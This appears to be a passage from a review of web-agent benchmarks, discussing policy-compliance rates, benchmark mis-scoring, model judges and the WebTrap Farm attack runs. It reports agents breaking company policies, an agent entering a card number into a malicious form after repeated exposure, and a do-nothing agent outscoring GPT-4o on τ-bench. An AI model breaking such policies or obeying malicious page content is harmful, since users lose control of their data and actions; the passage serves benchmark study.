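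| Agent | Completed | Completed within policy | Within policy in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | about 34% | 20% | 5.0% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 3.0% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 2.0% |

WebVoyager obeyed the policies in about 80% of the tasks it completed, compared with nearly 60% for the other two agents. But it seldom reached the points where a policy applied, so Levy and colleagues do not take the higher rate as a sign that it is better at following policies. The same problem led Wu and colleagues to use twins.

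The share of tasks completed within policy also fell as the number of policies rose, from 18.2% with one policy to 7.1% with five or more, although the completion rate ignoring policies hardly changed. Each policy a company adds may give the agent another chance to break one, as well as adding protection. The drop is roughly what one would expect if the agent had an independent chance of about one in four of breaking each policy, since it would then obey all five about 24% of the time.

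These results are from the current version of the paper, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer agents may do much better. The paper is also unclear about how many attempts its rates cover. It states that a task counted as a success if any of three attempts succeeded, but also that each agent went through the set once. If the rates cover three attempts, a user who tries only once should expect a success rate below 24.3%.

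Researchers still use the benchmark. *SkillHarness* (2026), for example, takes its policies from ST-WebAgentBench in a study of how agents can learn skills safely.

One of the policies tells the agent to report the problem and stop if a maintenance notice appears. In WAREX, an agent that stopped after a temporary server error failed the task. Both rules are reasonable, but an agent that always stops would do well under the first and badly under the second. The agent may not be able to tell from the page whether the fault will last ten seconds or all day. A fair score would have to depend on whether a retry was safe and likely to work.

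### Whether outcomes are really harder to score

A good argument against the view that long runs are harder to assess is that a web task often leaves a definite result, such as one order for one product in the shop's database, whereas free text can be right or wrong in many ways. A program can check this result without any judgement and, as in BreakingWeb, catch false claims of success.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They found that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong, either because the agent had done the task or because the task was impossible.

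| Benchmark | What decides success | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | Records stored by the application | 0 of 24 |
| VisualWebArena | Answer, address and page content, including images | 3 of 23 |
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer | 10 of 57 |
| WebArena | Answer, address and page content | 5 of 23 |
| AssistantBench | Answer compared with a reference | 5 of 23 |

WorkArena's perfect result supports the objection, though with 24 runs the true error rate could be as high as about 12%. WebArena's errors came from matching answers too strictly. In one case, an agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, and the program still recorded a failure. If 22% of the recorded failures were really successes for an agent that scored 60%, its real success rate would be about 69%. OSWorld also checks the state of the computer, but its programs rejected valid solutions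 that its developers had not foreseen.

The audit covered only recorded failures, so it could not find runs that a benchmark had wrongly passed. Checks of the final state can also wrongly pass runs. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the right response is sometimes to refuse a request and change nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing would score 38% on these tasks, while GPT-4o scored about 35%. The do-nothing agent's pass^k score would also stay at 38% for every value of k, because pass^k credits any behaviour that passes every time.

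Free text can also be easy to score. For the harmful requests in WebTrap Farm, GPT-4o judged the agents' written output and agreed with two human annotators in 99.55% of 672 cases. Model judges do worse when assessing a whole run. *WebForge* cites a study in which a GPT-4o judge agreed with people about agents' runs only 68% of the time. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) reports that Odysseys also found that asking a model to judge a complete run was inadequate for long tasks.

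*WebPageBench* (2026) classifies web-agent benchmarks by whether they judge success with a reference answer, a model judge, a check of the site's state, or a mixture of these. Kerboua and colleagues use a mixture. Each task has several written criteria, some about actions and some about results. If a criterion has one clear answer, a program decides whether it is met. Otherwise, the evaluation checks the site's data, then searches for patterns in the agent's actions, and finally uses a model judge. A pass from any of these three is enough. This helps correct but unexpected solutions pass, but it also gives a wrong solution up to three chances to pass.

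The objection therefore holds for many final results but not for robustness. An agent that recovered from a lost connection and one that never lost its connection can leave identical orders in the database. An agent that viewed the user's bank account for no reason may leave no trace there. To measure recovery or safe conduct, the tester needs a record of the faults and the agent's actions, and must decide which actions were acceptable. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, adds that programmed checks drift less than model judges but can still be brittle or apply to ambiguous instructions.

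### Runs that a network error interrupts

WebTrap Farm requires one completed run for each task. If a network error or a rate limit interrupts a run, Wu and colleagues repeat it until the agent reaches a natural end. This is sensible for comparing defences, because an agent that stopped when its connection failed has not resisted anything. But the 32.55% therefore excludes the effects of transient errors like those WAREX injects.

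An error could change the result in either direction. If the agent gives up, as GPT-4o often did in WAREX, it may never reach the harmful action. If it keeps trying, it may face the same malicious form several times, as Skyvern 1.0 did before it entered the card number. A lost server reply could also make an agent face the same form repeatedly.

To measure this, a tester could run every attack and every twin with and without the error. The twin runs would show whether the agent could still do the task after the error, and the attack runs would show whether it had become less careful. Running the 505 attacks on six harnesses and seven models already takes 21,210 runs. Adding the twins and the error would raise the total to 84,840, for only one type of error at one step.
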